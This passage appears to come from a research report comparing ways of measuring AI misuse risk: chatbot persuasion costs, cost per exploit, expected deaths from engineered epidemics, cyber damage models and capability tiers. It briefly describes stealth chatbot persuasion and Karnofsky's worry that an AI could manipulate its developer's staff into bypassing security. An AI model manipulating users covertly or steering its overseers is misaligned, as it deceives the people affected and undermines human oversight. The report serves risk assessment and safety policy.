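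A larger uncertainty is how well advertisements work in the real world, where people often ignore them. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what share of the effect measured in experiments would remain there. Answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used 1%, because field studies of campaigning often find very small effects and experts tend to be overconfident. But the researchers assumed chatbots would keep their full effect.

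At these prices, the cost of persuading one voter through advertising is $1 divided by the share of the advertisement's effect that survives. That is $100 if 1% survives, but only about $7 at the experts' median of 14%. Advertisements become cheaper than the cheapest chatbot method once about 2% of the effect survives. These figures assume a price of $50 per thousand views, which came from campaign practitioners, but Google's own data gave $2.70 to $8.10. At Google's prices, advertisements would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even if only 1% of their effect survived. The study therefore doesn't establish that chatbots are the cheaper way to persuade people, and the researchers acknowledge that their assumptions favour the chatbot.

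Chatbots have become more persuasive since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. On the tuition policy, the models immediately raised support by an average of 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a human advocate's video. If the lasting effect has grown in the same proportion, a chatbot would now cost roughly $32 to $49 per persuaded voter, still several times the $7 for advertisements.

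A low cost per person persuaded is also of limited use if the method can reach few people. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500. On Meta, fewer than 1% of the people who saw the paid advertisement wrote two or more messages, so showing it to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000. Chen and colleagues conclude that ordinary advertising is easier to scale, but their figures support this only if more than 1% of its effect survives. A month of YouTube advertisements would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 if 1% of the effect survives, or 294,000 if 14% does.

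*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally for measuring reach. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average ones.

A company that already runs a popular chatbot wouldn't have to recruit anyone, so it would spend almost nothing on advertising. Its main loss from persuading more forcefully would be the users who noticed and left. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, people who used the stealth chatbot were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

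### Cheaper persuasion as a warning sign

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes a set of tripwires, which are capabilities that trigger stronger safeguards once an AI has them. The tripwire for persuasion is the ability to dramatically increase the effect of professional persuasion per dollar, with the effect measured, for example, by the number of people who change their vote.

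To test whether AI lowers the cost of persuasion, Karnofsky suggests challenging persuasion professionals to design the most cost-effective AI campaign they can, then comparing it with the best traditional methods in a randomised trial. A model may look harmless only because nobody has found a good way to use it, and professionals are more likely to find one.

Karnofsky worries about unequal access to such a model. If AI companies ban political persuasion, campaigns willing to break the rules gain an advantage. If companies allow it, wealth may buy more political power. A large gain in cost-effectiveness could also be an early sign that an AI has more extreme abilities, such as manipulating its developer's staff into bypassing security.

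Chen and colleagues' estimates show how hard it could be to tell whether a model has crossed this tripwire, because the result depends more on how well advertisements work than on anything about the AI. The fall from $100 to $48 is about a twofold gain, but if advertisements keep 14% of their effect, the chatbots cost seven to ten times as much as advertising.

The tripwire is a weaker guide to whether an AI could manipulate its developer's staff. Most of a campaign's cost is in getting strangers into a conversation, whereas employees already talk to the model as part of their job. Better-targeted advertisements could also make AI campaigns much cheaper without making the model more persuasive.

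### The price of an exploit

Several studies of hacking give a cost per exploit, or enough information to calculate one. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested small, reusable pieces of web software. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) ran AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark with 869 cases, and reported the number of successful exploits per $1,000, counting the cost of failed cases. Two of the models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

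| Target | Model or system | Cost per exploit or flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Small web software packages | The study's own AI system | $0.05 |
| ExploitGym | GLM-5.2 | $53 |
| ExploitGym | GLM-5.3 | $116 |
| ExploitGym | GPT-5.5 | $239 |
| New smart contracts | GPT-5 | $1,738 |

The highest figure is about 35,000 times the lowest, mainly because the tasks differ so much. An exploit for a small package and an exploit for a well-protected operating system each count as one. The way exploits are counted can also change the cost within a single study. The 5-cent figure counts several exploits in the same package separately, while the cost per successfully exploited package was about 8 cents.

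A model can have the lowest cost per exploit without being the most capable. GLM-5.2's exploits cost less than half as much as GLM-5.3's, but GLM-5.3 exploited more of the benchmark. A weaker model can have a low average cost because it succeeds only on easy targets, and spending more on it may not produce exploits for any of the hard ones.

Failures can cost more than successes, because an agent that is stuck may keep trying. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The average cost was $4.00 to $4.70 per case, including failures. In one of the two settings, the most expensive success cost $14.30 and the most expensive failure cost $31.30.

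Benchmarks also leave out the cost of searching for a flaw when they use targets already known to have one. In the main part of the smart-contract study, AI models exploited 207 of 405 contracts and stole a simulated $550.1 million. Anthropic, which ran the study with the research programme MATS, cautions that this figure can't be turned into a profit estimate, because every contract in the set was known to be vulnerable. When the models had to search new contracts for flaws, the simulated total was $3,694.

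None of these figures shows how much AI has lowered the cost, because that would require knowing what it costs to pay people to attack the same targets, and *DoGNAVY-Exploit* compares AI systems with each other. Anthropic says that the cost of finding and exploiting software flaws has "dropped dramatically", which is plausible given how quickly agents now complete tasks that take experts hours.

Market prices are a poor substitute for the missing human figure. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that brokers offer millions of dollars for complete attacks on modern phones and browsers. At that price, buyers want an attack that works reliably on up-to-date devices and that nobody else knows about. This is a different product from the exploits that cost $239 each to produce with GPT-5.5, so dividing $1 million by $239 to get a 4,000-fold saving isn't a like-for-like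 comparison. The paper argues that cheaper AI work doesn't bring the price of a complete attack down to the cost of running a model.

The cost that matters for an attacker is that of the cheapest model that works, which may not be the newest. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos model as very expensive to run, but adds that the company Aisle reproduced Mythos's published results with smaller, cheaper models. This doesn't show that the smaller models could have found the flaws as cheaply on their own, because reproducing a discovery is easier than making it when researchers already know what to look for.

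### What the attacker earns and what the victim loses

Researchers who value an attack in dollars, instead of counting exploits, have to choose between measuring the attacker's gain and the victim's loss. The choice matters little for stolen cryptocurrency, because the thief gains roughly what the victim loses. In most attacks on companies, however, much of the victim's loss never reaches the attacker. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) cites an average cost of $4.44 million per security breach, and an average of about 241 days to identify and contain one.

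Suppose a gang spends $10,000 on an attack, collects a $200,000 ransom and causes $4.44 million in damage. It has spent 5 cents per dollar earned and about a fifth of a cent per dollar of damage. The cost per dollar earned helps predict which attacks criminals will attempt, while the cost per dollar of damage comes closer to measuring harm. For a saboteur who wants no ransom, only the cost per dollar of damage can be calculated.

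Flaws are also worth money to defenders. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* describes a smart-contract benchmark that scores AI agents partly by the security-audit rewards for the flaws they find, so serious flaws count for more than trivial ones. However, a reward reflects what a project was willing to pay for the discovery, which could be far less than a thief could steal by exploiting the flaw.

### Why money is rarely the limit in biology

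There appears to be no sound published estimate of how much AI lowers the cost of a biological attack, and such an estimate might miss most of the danger. Karnofsky argues that someone with the right expertise could plausibly produce some chemical or biological weapons on a relatively modest budget. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them would want to use it to make weapons. If this is right, the main danger is that AI could take the place of an expert adviser, and any money it saves is secondary.

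Cost per success is a poor measure of how much AI helps a novice. If the novice has no chance of success without AI, the cost per success is undefined, because no amount of spending would produce a success. If AI raised the chance to 1%, the cost per success would become 100 times the cost of an attempt. The same AI might save a trained scientist only a small part of the budget. An average across both people would hide the change that matters, which is that the novice might now succeed.

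The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues supports the view that money alone isn't enough to succeed, since participants had a laboratory and materials but hardly any finished.

Money can't remove some obstacles. If suppliers refuse to sell a material to an unverified customer, offering more may only attract attention. Karnofsky points out that effective restrictions on materials and DNA synthesis could reduce the risk even if AI provided expert advice. Governments have more money, but a secret weapons programme can't easily hire leading scientists. Karnofsky suggests that using AI could be easier and less risky for such a programme than recruiting them. Comparing salaries with computing bills would leave out the benefit of secrecy.

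### Fixed costs and thresholds

Dividing total spending by outcomes gives a stable price only if each additional outcome costs about the same. Many projects also have a fixed cost, *F*, which the attacker pays before the first attempt. With *n* attempts, the average becomes

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{F}{n\,p} + \frac{c}{p}$$

Suppose a criminal group has a fixed cost of $200,000 for specialists and tools, plus $100 per successful attack. Ten attacks cost $20,100 each, and 10,000 cost $120 each. If AI cuts the fixed cost to $2,000, the cost per attack falls by about $20 for the large operation, and from $20,100 to $300 for someone planning ten attacks. Lower fixed costs may therefore do more to bring in new attackers than to help established ones, and a study that assumes large-scale operation will not measure that effect.

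Published estimates tend to omit fixed costs. Chen and colleagues ran four pilot studies to improve their chatbot's instructions, but their cost per persuaded voter covers only recruitment and running the model. The costs given for the smart-contract search and the web-package exploits likewise include only fees for using AI models, not the labour of building the software that directs the agents.

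An average price is also misleading where partial success achieves nothing, as in elections and biological projects. Persuading the 5,001 people needed to overturn a 10,000-vote margin would cost $240,000 to $370,000 at Chen and colleagues' chatbot prices, if every survey response became a real switch of vote. A campaign that spent half as much would still lose. It could also run out of voters to persuade, because the 5,500 people Prolific could deliver live all over the country and a close state election needs them in one state.

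### How defenders change the price

The cost of an attack also depends on what defenders do after the AI becomes available. For example, Karnofsky suggests that if AI makes large-scale fraud easier, early incidents may lead banks to invest more in detection, perhaps using the same AI, before the damage becomes very large.

In hacking, suppose AI cuts the cost of an exploit from $10,000 to $1,000, but defenders also use AI to find and fix flaws, so the share of exploits that still work when used falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 20. A successful breach still costs $20,000 on average. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* argues that AI especially helps defenders with work that many of them couldn't afford before, such as reading unfamiliar code, confirming that a flaw is real and drafting a fix. But Karnofsky warns that a large enough supply of powerful exploits might overwhelm defenders'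 ability to release fixes.

Competition can also raise the price of persuasion. Chen and colleagues note that advertising gets more expensive close to a major election, when several campaigns want the same space. If rival campaigns all adopt chatbots, each may pay more to reach people while their effects partly cancel out. Velez and colleagues suggest checking for hidden persuasion through independent audits that compare a chatbot's answers to the same questions over time. Defenders and rivals will soon change the conditions under which a cost was measured just before a model's release, although attacks that come before they adapt may still do serious harm.

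### A common price needs a common harm

At the lowest prices above, about $50 buys either one persuaded voter or one exploit on ExploitGym. The equal price doesn't make them equally dangerous, since the exploit might affect a program that nobody uses and the voter might live where the election isn't close. Cost per effect is measured in dollars in every domain, but the effect may be a persuaded voter, an exploit or a death, and the cost of producing each doesn't show how their harms compare.

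When choosing tripwires, Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. For biological weapons, he cited the trillions of dollars lost in the COVID-19 pandemic, and for hacking, the estimated $10 billion in damage from the 2017 NotPetya attack. He found the damage from a manipulated election too hard to quantify, but included persuasion because he judged that its harm could plausibly be as large.

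Dividing the cost of each field's outcome without AI by its cost with AI would allow comparison across fields without a common harm. A ratio of 2 would mean that AI had halved the cost. The ratio can currently be calculated only for persuasion, where it ranges from about 2 down to 0.1, depending on how much of an advertisement's effect survives. For hacking, the cost of humans attacking the same targets is missing, and for biology both costs are missing. Even if the ratio were available for all three fields, it would not measure how much harm each outcome does, a limitation it shares with the uplift ratio.

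## Expected deaths and monetary damage

Expected annual harm is the average number of deaths or amount of money lost per year across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year, even though nobody dies in most years. Unlike the uplift ratio and cost per effect, this scale measures the harm itself, but researchers can't observe most of the inputs.

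Expected harm is the number of actors multiplied by the attempts per actor, the chance of success and the damage per success. AI's contribution is the difference between expected harm with AI and without it. Suppose 500 gangs each attack 20 firms a year, succeed 10% of the time and do $100,000 of damage per success. Expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI draws in another 100 gangs, lets each gang attack 30 firms a year, and raises the success rate to 15% and the damage per success to $120,000, expected harm rises to $324 million a year. The total more than triples even though no single factor rises by more than half. An uplift trial that measured only the success rate would find a ratio of 1.5.

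### From guesses to a range

For ransomware, researchers can take some of these numbers from crime surveys, but for an engineered epidemic they rely on expert elicitation. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk-management organisation, use a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Specialists first estimate each factor on their own, giving a best guess and a range. They then discuss their differences and revise their answers, and the organisers combine the results.

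Monte Carlo simulation shows how far off an estimate might be, which multiplying the best guesses into a single number would hide. A computer picks a random value for each factor, choosing more likely values more often, and multiplies them. One run might combine 300 gangs with a 12% success rate, and the next 900 gangs with a 5% success rate. After 100,000 runs, the results give a median, with half the runs below it, and a 90% interval, the range left after removing the lowest and highest 5%. The interval reflects only the experts' own uncertainty, so more runs won't correct a mistake they all share.

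When a few outcomes are enormous, the median can be far below the average. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives the example of an epidemic with a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The average is about 1.05 million deaths (the paper gives 1.4 million, an arithmetic error), and 96% of it comes from the 10% chance of 10 million deaths. Expected harm is an average, so it can depend mostly on rare disasters, for which there is the least evidence.

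### A lone attacker and an epidemic

Righetti, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, estimates the danger that an individual or a very small group will engineer a virus and start an epidemic. The model leaves out states, larger groups and weapons such as anthrax. It compares a baseline without further AI progress with a scenario in which AI has crossed two thresholds. One is that a randomised trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The other is that a panel of judges finds the attack plans that such graduates write with AI satisfactory.

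The model has six parameters. An arrow marks a change from the baseline to the AI scenario, and an epidemic means an outbreak that kills at least 10,000 people.

| Parameter | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
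| Share of those who would also succeed in real conditions | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts per million capable people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that an attempt causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Righetti's summary table labels the third row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the study's other figures are consistent with it only if it is the share who get through.

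At baseline, these figures imply about 20,000 capable PhDs, 66,000 capable graduates and 66,000 capable others. Multiplying each group by its rate of attempts gives a total of 0.0087 attempts a year, or one every 115 years. If each attempt has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, the risk is 0.17% a year, close to the 0.15% that Righetti reports. The same calculation for the AI scenario gives 1.4%, while Righetti reports 1.05%. Some of that gap arises because other tables in the study use 26% instead of 33% in the third row, which would lower the result to 1.1%.

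The death tolls match less closely. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the table implies about 4,300 expected deaths a year at baseline and 34,000 in the AI scenario, but Righetti reports 2,000 and 14,000. They differ probably mainly because the reported totals are medians from 100,000 Monte Carlo runs, whereas 2.5 million is an average. Righetti's range of deaths per epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million, and the median of such a skewed range is about 1 million. Multiplying 1 million by the reported probabilities gives 1,500 and 10,500 deaths, much closer to the published totals.

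Strictly speaking, the headline figures aren't expected deaths, because they aren't averages. If the simulated totals follow a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), Righetti's intervals imply averages of roughly 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and 58,000 in the AI scenario. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year, about four times the 12,000 that Righetti reports.

Those intervals are wide, from 146 to 35,000 deaths a year at baseline and from 1,200 to 305,000 in the AI scenario. The same unknowns affect both totals, so if the true baseline is near the top of its range, the true figure for the AI scenario probably is too. The overlap between the intervals therefore doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

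Most of the increase comes from assumptions rather than the trial result that defines the scenario. If AI raised only the graduates' laboratory success, from 1% to 11%, the yearly chance of an epidemic would go from 0.17% to about 0.57%. The rest of the rise to 1.4% depends on Righetti's judgement that an AI this helpful would also double the PhDs' success rate, help people without science degrees, and encourage more people to try. Help with planning adds nothing to the total, because Righetti assumes it only makes up for the lower ability of the extra people who get that far.

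The evidence is weakest on how many people would try. Righetti's reference points include the rate at which Americans have tried to assassinate US presidents, roughly one attempt per 10 million people per year. Government agencies with secret records of foiled plots might be able to improve the estimate of how many would try, but testing an AI model can't. Tests can show whether AI has crossed the laboratory threshold, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that mid-2025 models had not, since its results rule out a gain of 10 percentage points.

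Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their combined median rose from 0.1% to 0.6% for the yearly chance of an epidemic, and from 2,000 to 8,000 for deaths. The specialists' median for deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000, an increase one sixth the size of Righetti's. All the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates, which may have drawn their own estimates closer to Righetti's. A separate survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters who had not seen the draft's estimates found that the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.3% to about 2%. Righetti suggests that the survey's baseline may be higher because the survey also covered laboratory accidents.

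### Nine attacks, one worm and all cybercrime

The most detailed models for hacking come from SaferAI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, each with a particular type of attacker, target and method, such as ransomware from an experienced criminal group or the disruption of infrastructure by a team with the resources of a state. It divides each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, and uses threat reports and past cases to estimate the yearly damage without AI.

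They then estimated how each factor would change if the attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty on two benchmarks. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench uses real flaws for which companies have paid rewards. The resulting curve converts a benchmark score into expected damage, so researchers can estimate the risk from a new model without consulting the experts again.

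Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI on one of the attacks. For the other eight, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human checked for implausible answers. On the attack that both groups estimated, the language models' probabilities were mostly similar to the humans', but their figures for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were often lower. The risk estimates for the other eight attacks may therefore be lower than human experts would have given.

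In seven of the nine models, AI from late 2025 raised the expected damage, and an AI able to solve every task on both benchmarks raised it much further. All four factors contributed, and none was the main cause across the nine models. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact dollar figures. SaferAI says it is now applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it does not appear to have published a biological model yet.

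*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines one kind of attack in more depth: the worm, which is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Halstead and Righetti estimate that two worms that locked or destroyed data in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. No other worm of this kind has caused $1 billion of damage since 2009, so the average loss from such attacks has been a little under $1 billion a year.

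Both worms used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group had leaked in April of that year. Halstead and Righetti conclude that developing exploits this powerful is the main obstacle to such attacks. In their scenario, AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop such an exploit in three months, and anyone can download the AI without safeguards. They modelled the damage using attackers' capability and willingness as inputs, and also asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters directly about the overall risk.

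| Estimate for worms | Without the new capability | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model: yearly damage from the first major worm | Not given here | $1–10 billion higher |
| Median expert: chance of a $10 billion worm in 2026 | About 12% | 41% |
| Median superforecaster: chance of a $10 billion worm in 2026 | About 5% | 15% |
| Median expert: damage from all worms in 2026 | $15 billion | $67 billion |
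| Median superforecaster: damage from all worms in 2026 | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti consider the direct estimates of $10 billion and $15 billion without the new capability implausible because they are more than ten times the historical average. Respondents produced these estimates by assigning probabilities to ranges of damage, which helps explain why they are so high. The median superforecaster gave a 35% chance to damage between $100 million and $1 billion, and a 0.1% chance to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. The larger losses are 10,000 times the smaller ones, so the 0.1% chance adds about 29 times as much to expected damage as the 35% chance. Few people can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, but choosing 0.01% would cut the contribution of the larger losses from $1–10 billion a year to $0.1–1 billion.

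The proportional increase is more consistent than the dollar amounts. Respondents' median estimates were about three to five times as high with the new capability as without it, whether they estimated the chance of a large attack or the total damage. Comparing how much AI multiplies each risk would therefore be more reliable than comparing how much damage it adds, though the multiplier, like the uplift ratio, would leave out the size of the original risk.

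The scenario may already be close. The median expert expected AI to reach this capability in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but these forecasts predate Anthropic's Mythos model. Halstead and Righetti now call the dates conservative and say it is hard to rule out that a Mythos-level model would qualify if anyone could download it without safeguards.

Worms are only a small part of cybercrime. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* compares 27 existing estimates, which range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. It also uses victim surveys and security spending figures to produce a new estimate of about $500 billion a year. Individuals lose $200 billion, businesses lose or spend $200 billion as a result of attacks, and defence costs another $100 billion.

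If AI raised this total by 20%, it would add $100 billion, which is around the level at which some companies' policies call for extra safeguards. The 20% is the increase needed to reach $100 billion, not a forecast. The total is uncertain, with a 90% interval for the yearly cost of cybercrime of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the increase needed could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. The total also includes spending on defence, so a firm that buys better protection because of AI adds to the measured damage even if the protection works.

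### What a death is worth in dollars

Righetti estimates deaths and the cyber studies estimate monetary damage, so comparing them requires a dollar value per death. Righetti uses $8.75 million, based on US government guidance on the value of a statistical life. This value reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 10,000 people would pay $875 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $8.75 million to prevent one death on average. At that value, 12,000 extra deaths a year come to $105 billion, which Righetti rounds to $100 billion. Dividing $100 billion by 12,000 gives about $8 million per death, which is just Righetti's assumed value after rounding.

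Righetti lists several other possible dollar values for a death. Legal and company thresholds also imply such values if the number of deaths and the amount of damage in each threshold are meant to be equally bad. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk partly by an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

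| Basis for the price | Price per death | Value of 12,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Value of life adjusted for income | $1.3 million | $16 billion |
| $100,000 per year of life, for 30 years | $3 million | $36 billion |
| US government guidance | $8.75 million | $105 billion |
| SB 53, if 50 deaths equal $1 billion | $20 million | $240 billion |
| OpenAI, if 1,000 deaths equal $100 billion | $100 million | $1.2 trillion |

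The dollar value assigned to a death can change which risk ranks higher. Righetti's reviewers put the added epidemic deaths at 6,000 a year, or $53 billion at the US government's value per death, which is almost the same as the $52 billion that the median expert in the worm survey added for AI. At $3 million per death, the epidemic risk would be about a third of the worm risk, and at $20 million it would be more than twice as large.

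The prices per death implied by the SB 53 and OpenAI thresholds are probably unintended. Legislators or companies can choose a number of deaths and an amount of damage that each seem serious enough to require action, without deciding that the two are equally bad. Similarly, an airline may charge extra for a bag that weighs more than 23 kilograms or measures more than 158 centimetres, without considering a kilogram equal to seven centimetres. Both thresholds also count injuries, which makes a price per death even harder to infer.

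Two risks with the same expected annual harm can fall on opposite sides of a threshold for a single incident. In Righetti's AI scenario, an epidemic occurs in about one year in 100, but the average epidemic would kill 2.5 million people and far exceed either threshold. An extra $100 billion of cybercrime could consist of millions of small thefts, each far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold. GovAI notes that company policies typically focus on single large events, but that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers could also cover many smaller attacks.

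Righetti concludes that the AI scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The case is stronger for deaths than for monetary damage, because the value of a statistical life is not a measure of economic damage. Righetti estimates that each pandemic death comes with about $570,000 of lost economic output, so 12,000 deaths would mean only about $7 billion in lost output.

### Persuasion has no comparable estimate

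There appears to be no published estimate of the expected deaths or monetary damage from AI persuasion. Murray and colleagues designed their method to also cover harmful manipulation, but have so far applied it only to hacking. An estimate for an election would have to start from a measured change of opinion and then estimate the effect of several steps that the trials don't cover.

The change in opinion has to last until the election. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that most of the effect of talking to GPT-4o had faded after a month, and an election may be many months away, with voters hearing from the other side in the meantime. People also have to act on their new opinion, and the petition experiments showed that they may not. Finally, researchers have to work out how the election would have gone without the AI. In a close race, a news story or a rival's advertisements might also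 have been enough to change the result, so there may be no single correct way to divide responsibility.

The result of the election then needs a value. Suppose an AI campaign raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 51%, and the candidate's policies would cost the country $100 billion more than the opponent's. The campaign's expected damage is $1 billion. But the candidate's supporters might say the same policies would save the country $100 billion, which would give the campaign an expected benefit of $1 billion. Estimates of deaths in an epidemic don't have this problem, because almost everyone agrees the deaths are bad.

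The harm from some persuasion is easier to count. If a chatbot talked 100,000 people out of a treatment that prevents one death per 1,000 patients, about 100 more of them would die. Fraud also causes measurable financial losses, but GovAI's definition of cybercrime includes internet-enabled fraud. Anyone comparing the domains would have to classify each AI scam as either persuasion or cybercrime to avoid counting the same loss twice.

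Even a good estimate in dollars would leave out much of what people fear from AI persuasion. If a campaign deceives millions of voters but doesn't change the result, its damage on this scale could be zero. Loss of trust in elections is also hard to price. The cyber estimates have a similar gap, since Halstead and Righetti exclude the political effects of worms, including NotPetya's part in Russia's campaign against Ukraine. But they can still count lost business and the cost of repairing computers, whereas most of the harm from election manipulation is political. Omitting persuasion from a ranking by dollars would mean treating its unknown harm as zero.

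### Should experts estimate the steps or the total?

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, has argued that SaferAI would get better estimates by asking experts directly about the total damage. The experts could then use everything they know about an AI model, including what its benchmark scores don't show. Roger thinks step-by-step calculation is more useful for nuclear plants than for hacking, where the steps may leave out something that would greatly change the answer. For example, if AI makes an attack very profitable, many more criminals may take it up. Heavy losses may also lead companies to improve their defences or governments to intervene.

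SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and they cite older studies in which estimating the parts gave better results than estimating the whole. Experts answering a broad question may also each be imagining a different attack without realising it. A breakdown also identifies the steps at which AI helps attackers most, so defenders know where to concentrate. But the researchers concede that combining the answers may introduce enough error to cancel these gains, and they haven't tested whether it does.

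They also argue that experts agree more readily on narrow questions, but Roger doubts that this is an advantage. If experts agree on every step but still disagree on the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the organisers made that decision for them. Agreement on the steps would then hide the uncertainty about the total without reducing it.

The worm study used both approaches, so it gives some evidence on this dispute. The direct estimates of total damage were implausibly high, which counts against Roger's proposal. However, when respondents directly estimated the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, their answers implied about $1–2.4 billion of yearly damage without the new capability, roughly in line with history. The difficulty may therefore come from averaging over extreme losses rather than from asking about the overall risk. The step-by-step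 model avoided it partly because Halstead and Righetti set the range of damage themselves, at $1 billion to $150 billion.

Long chains of estimates also cause problems. One of Righetti's reviewers wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through". People can also set the later probabilities too low by forgetting that anyone who passed the earlier steps is probably unusually capable. Righetti warned the reviewers about this and let them give a final estimate different from the model's. Several did, but the final estimates were generally close to the model's.

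SaferAI's models assume that the factors are independent, so a high value for one doesn't make a high value for another more or less likely. Suppose 100 and 300 attacks are equally likely, and so are $1 million and $3 million of damage per attack. If the two factors are independent, expected damage is $400 million. If more attacks always come with more damage per attack, because profit attracts criminals, it is $500 million. If more attacks always come with less damage per attack, because defenders respond, it is $300 million. SaferAI could include such links, but experts would have to estimate their strength, which would add more guesses.

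The models also hold defences constant as AI improves. This would exaggerate the damage if defenders adopted AI as quickly as attackers, but organisations may differ widely in how fast they adopt it. In the worm survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that giving selected defenders a powerful AI model four months before its public release would reduce the risk. Several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough, because defenders would have so many flaws to fix.

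Comparing the models' predictions with real attacks would test them better than further argument, but SaferAI had not yet done this when it published the models. There are far more hacking incidents than biological attacks to learn from, but even the hacking records may not be good enough. GovAI concludes that under-reporting and changing definitions would make it impossible to directly detect a gradual rise in cybercrime, such as the 20% rise that would add $100 billion. Researchers could still use the data to refute a prediction that AI will multiply the damage tenfold.

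## Capability levels and rankings against human experts

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone can estimate how many deaths or how much damage it will cause. Many use capability levels, which are ordered descriptions of what a model can do, each of which a model has either reached or not. A company can write levels for any domain without forecasting attacks or losses, and several organisations have used them to assess persuasion, cyberattack and biological weapons side by side. Another common approach ranks a model against people, for example by the share of virologists it outscores.

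### One scale for three kinds of danger

OpenAI (2023) used a single scale, from low to critical, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The scale covered cybersecurity, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, as well as a model's ability to act on its own.

| Level | Cyberattack | CBRN threats | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps only with side tasks such as translation | About as useful as textbooks and search engines | Matches a low-quality article |
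| Medium | Makes attackers much faster at key tasks, for example more than twice as fast | Helps existing experts create a known threat | Matches typical human writing, or a conversation with a random person |
| High | Builds high-value exploits for well-protected targets by itself, or carries out an attack from a detailed plan | Helps an expert develop a new threat, or someone with basic training create one | Matches "a country-wide change agent" |
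| Critical | Builds working exploits for all software by itself, or devises and carries out new attacks from a general goal | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, lets anyone create a known one, or does all the engineering itself | Persuades almost anyone to act "against their natural interest" |

OpenAI committed to releasing only models graded medium or below with their safeguards in place, and to continuing development only of models graded high or below. It also planned to find the worst case by testing versions without safeguards that were trained specifically for the relevant misuse. OpenAI called its threshold estimates speculative.

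OpenAI published its models' grades in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its releases. In 2024 it graded GPT-4o low for cybersecurity, low for biological threats and medium for persuasion. Later that year it graded o1 low for cybersecurity and medium for both persuasion and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. GPT-4o only just reached medium for persuasion. Its political articles and chats were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they were more persuasive in 3 of 12 comparisons.

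GPT-4o's higher grade for persuasion is little evidence that it was more dangerous as a persuader than as a hacker, because medium meant something different in each category. It meant saving time for cyberattack, uplift to existing experts for CBRN, and matching ordinary people for persuasion. A typical adult in conversation meets the persuasion standard by definition, so GPT-4o had caught up with people at something most of them can do. Hardly anyone, by contrast, could give a weapons expert useful advice.

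OpenAI was concerned about models rated medium for persuasion because they can produce any content up to their level of persuasiveness for almost nothing, which it compared to "hiring a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". The danger came from the number of persuasion attempts, whereas a model rated medium for CBRN was dangerous because it could give better advice to a few people.

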